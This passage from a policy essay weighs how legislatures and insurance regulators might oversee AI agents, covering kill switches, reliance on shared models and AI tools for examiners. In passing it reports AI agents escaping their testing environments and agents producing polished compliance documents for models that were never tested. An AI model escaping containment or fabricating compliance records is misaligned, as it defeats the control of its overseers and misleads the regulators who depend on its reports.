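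Governor Kathy Hochul said the office could also explore a "kill switch" (Justin, 2026, *Gov. Hochul Says New York's New AI Compliance Office Could Explore 'Kill Switch'*). Under Connecticut's proposal, each insurer would be able to stop its own agent, while a switch on a frontier model could stop the agents of every company that relied on it. If 30 insurers used the model to pay claims, switching it off might be the right decision, but it would leave their customers waiting for payment. Block's suggestion that insurers plan for losing an agent would then become much more important.

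Twenty-six state attorneys general also asked Congress, in a letter dated September 23, 2026, for comprehensive federal regulation of the most advanced AI after AI agents escaped their testing environments. They warned that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system" (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*). Insurance commissioners and legislators generally want to keep Congress out of insurance, but they could consistently ask it to regulate the companies that build general models. A developer in California sells the same model in every state, and no insurance department is well placed to inspect how the company trained it.

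### Which rules need to change quickly

An insurance department's speed is more useful for learning what insurers are doing than for making them change it. Supporters of regulators can argue that fast-changing technology favors the institution that can revise its rules fastest, and that existing duties already cover AI agents. The NAIC did make revisions between June and August, but to a questionnaire that no state has to use. Giving insurers a new duty takes longer. Colorado, for example, still has no race test.

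Supporters of legislatures can answer that good statutes needn't keep up with the technology. California's rule that a health professional must make medical denials applies however capable an agent becomes. Legislators could write an equally simple rule for other insurance, requiring companies to be able to trace and reverse any automated change to a customer's coverage, and to repay what the change cost the customer. This rule wouldn't need a definition of "agent".

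Requiring human review also has a drawback that grows as AI improves. At the June panel, Fred Karlinsky of the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the ultimate goal as models that perform well enough not to need continuous human intervention, though he thought it premature to assume they had reached that point. If an agent eventually misreads 1 medical record in 1,000 and reviewers misread 10 in 1,000, a law that lets the reviewer overrule the agent may make decisions worse. A statute could let the insurance department relax the requirement for a particular use once insurers had shown, on real cases, that the agent did better alone.

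The case for the combined approach is strongest for more capable AI. The duty to trace, stop and reverse an agent's actions can stay the same for years, so it belongs in a statute. The tests will need regular revision, because an insurer might change its model three times in one year. A department is better placed to write them, but legislators should set a deadline and a fallback in case the department misses it. The usual objection to delegation is that the regulator may never finish. That risk is more serious for agents than for older models, because more decisions will go untested before the rule arrives.

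### When many insurers rely on one model

Imsirovic's warning about shared suppliers covered models and cloud providers as well as data. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has raised similar concerns. Insurers' dependence on the same suppliers can hurt customers even if every insurer has a good program of its own.

Suppose five insurers each wrongly refuse 4 percent of applicants, and their errors are unrelated. The chance that all five wrongly refuse the same person is 0.04⁵, or about 1 in 10 million, so an applicant like Walker can try another company. If all five use the same model to read the same medical record, they may make the same mistake, and the chance of five wrongful refusals could be as high as 1 in 25. Competition would no longer protect her, and each insurer could cite the other four refusals as evidence that it was right.

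No state insurance department can manage this alone, because it sees only how its own insurers depend on these models, many of which also serve banks and hospitals. The NAIC can combine what its members know, which gives regulators an advantage over individual legislatures. But legislatures are better able to regulate the developer. A state could require any company whose model supports consumer decisions to notify its business customers of important changes, which would protect the customers of landlords and lenders as well as those of insurers.

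Requiring insurers to use several models could force some of them to use worse ones. Imsirovic suggested that each company ask whether it understands how its system behaves, whether it can test and override it, and how hard the system would be to replace. Regulators could require an insurer to show that it can process applications for a week without its main vendor. That would be cheaper than running two models all year and would prepare the company for a shutdown ordered by the vendor or by a state.

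### AI tools for examiners and legislative staff

Regulators and legislatures can use AI too, which may reduce the staff shortages that weaken both. Examiners who check a random sample of 150 refusals can discover that an insurer confuses applicants with other people, but if the mistake affects 3 percent of refusals, they will identify only four or five of the people it harmed.

An AI tool could check every refusal. Suppose the insurer has refused 20,000 people and matched 600 of them to someone else's record. A tool that catches 90 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 2 percent of the correct files would send examiners 540 real errors and 388 false alarms. Checking those 928 files at half an hour each would take 464 hours, or about 12 weeks for one person. The department could then order the insurer to reconsider 540 applications, including Walker's, instead of just telling it to fix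 the matching program.

More capable AI tools would help insurance departments more than legislatures, because departments have the legal power to demand insurers' files. A legislature's staff could buy the same tools but would have few files to use them on. Departments would still need someone who could measure the tools' error rates, and they would have to keep medical and financial records away from any AI company with no right to them.

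Legislative staff could use AI to test draft definitions. Before Colorado passed its 2024 AI act, the state's analysts and courts disagreed about which systems the definition covered. Staff could have asked an AI tool to apply the draft definition to descriptions of 200 products, then examined the cases where its answer was uncertain. The tool couldn't settle which products the law ought to cover, but it could have shown legislators that they hadn't yet settled this themselves. If the exercise took only an afternoon, a short legislative session would be less of an obstacle.

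Insurers will use the same technology, which will make written evidence less informative. An agent can produce a polished written AI program for a company that has never tested a model, with a page reference for every item on the regulators' checklist. Examiners will have to rely more on records that are harder to invent, such as system logs, corrected prices and refunds to customers. They should also avoid checking an insurer with the same model it uses. If that model confuses Walker's illness with her father's when it sets her premium, it may well make the same mistake when it reviews her file.
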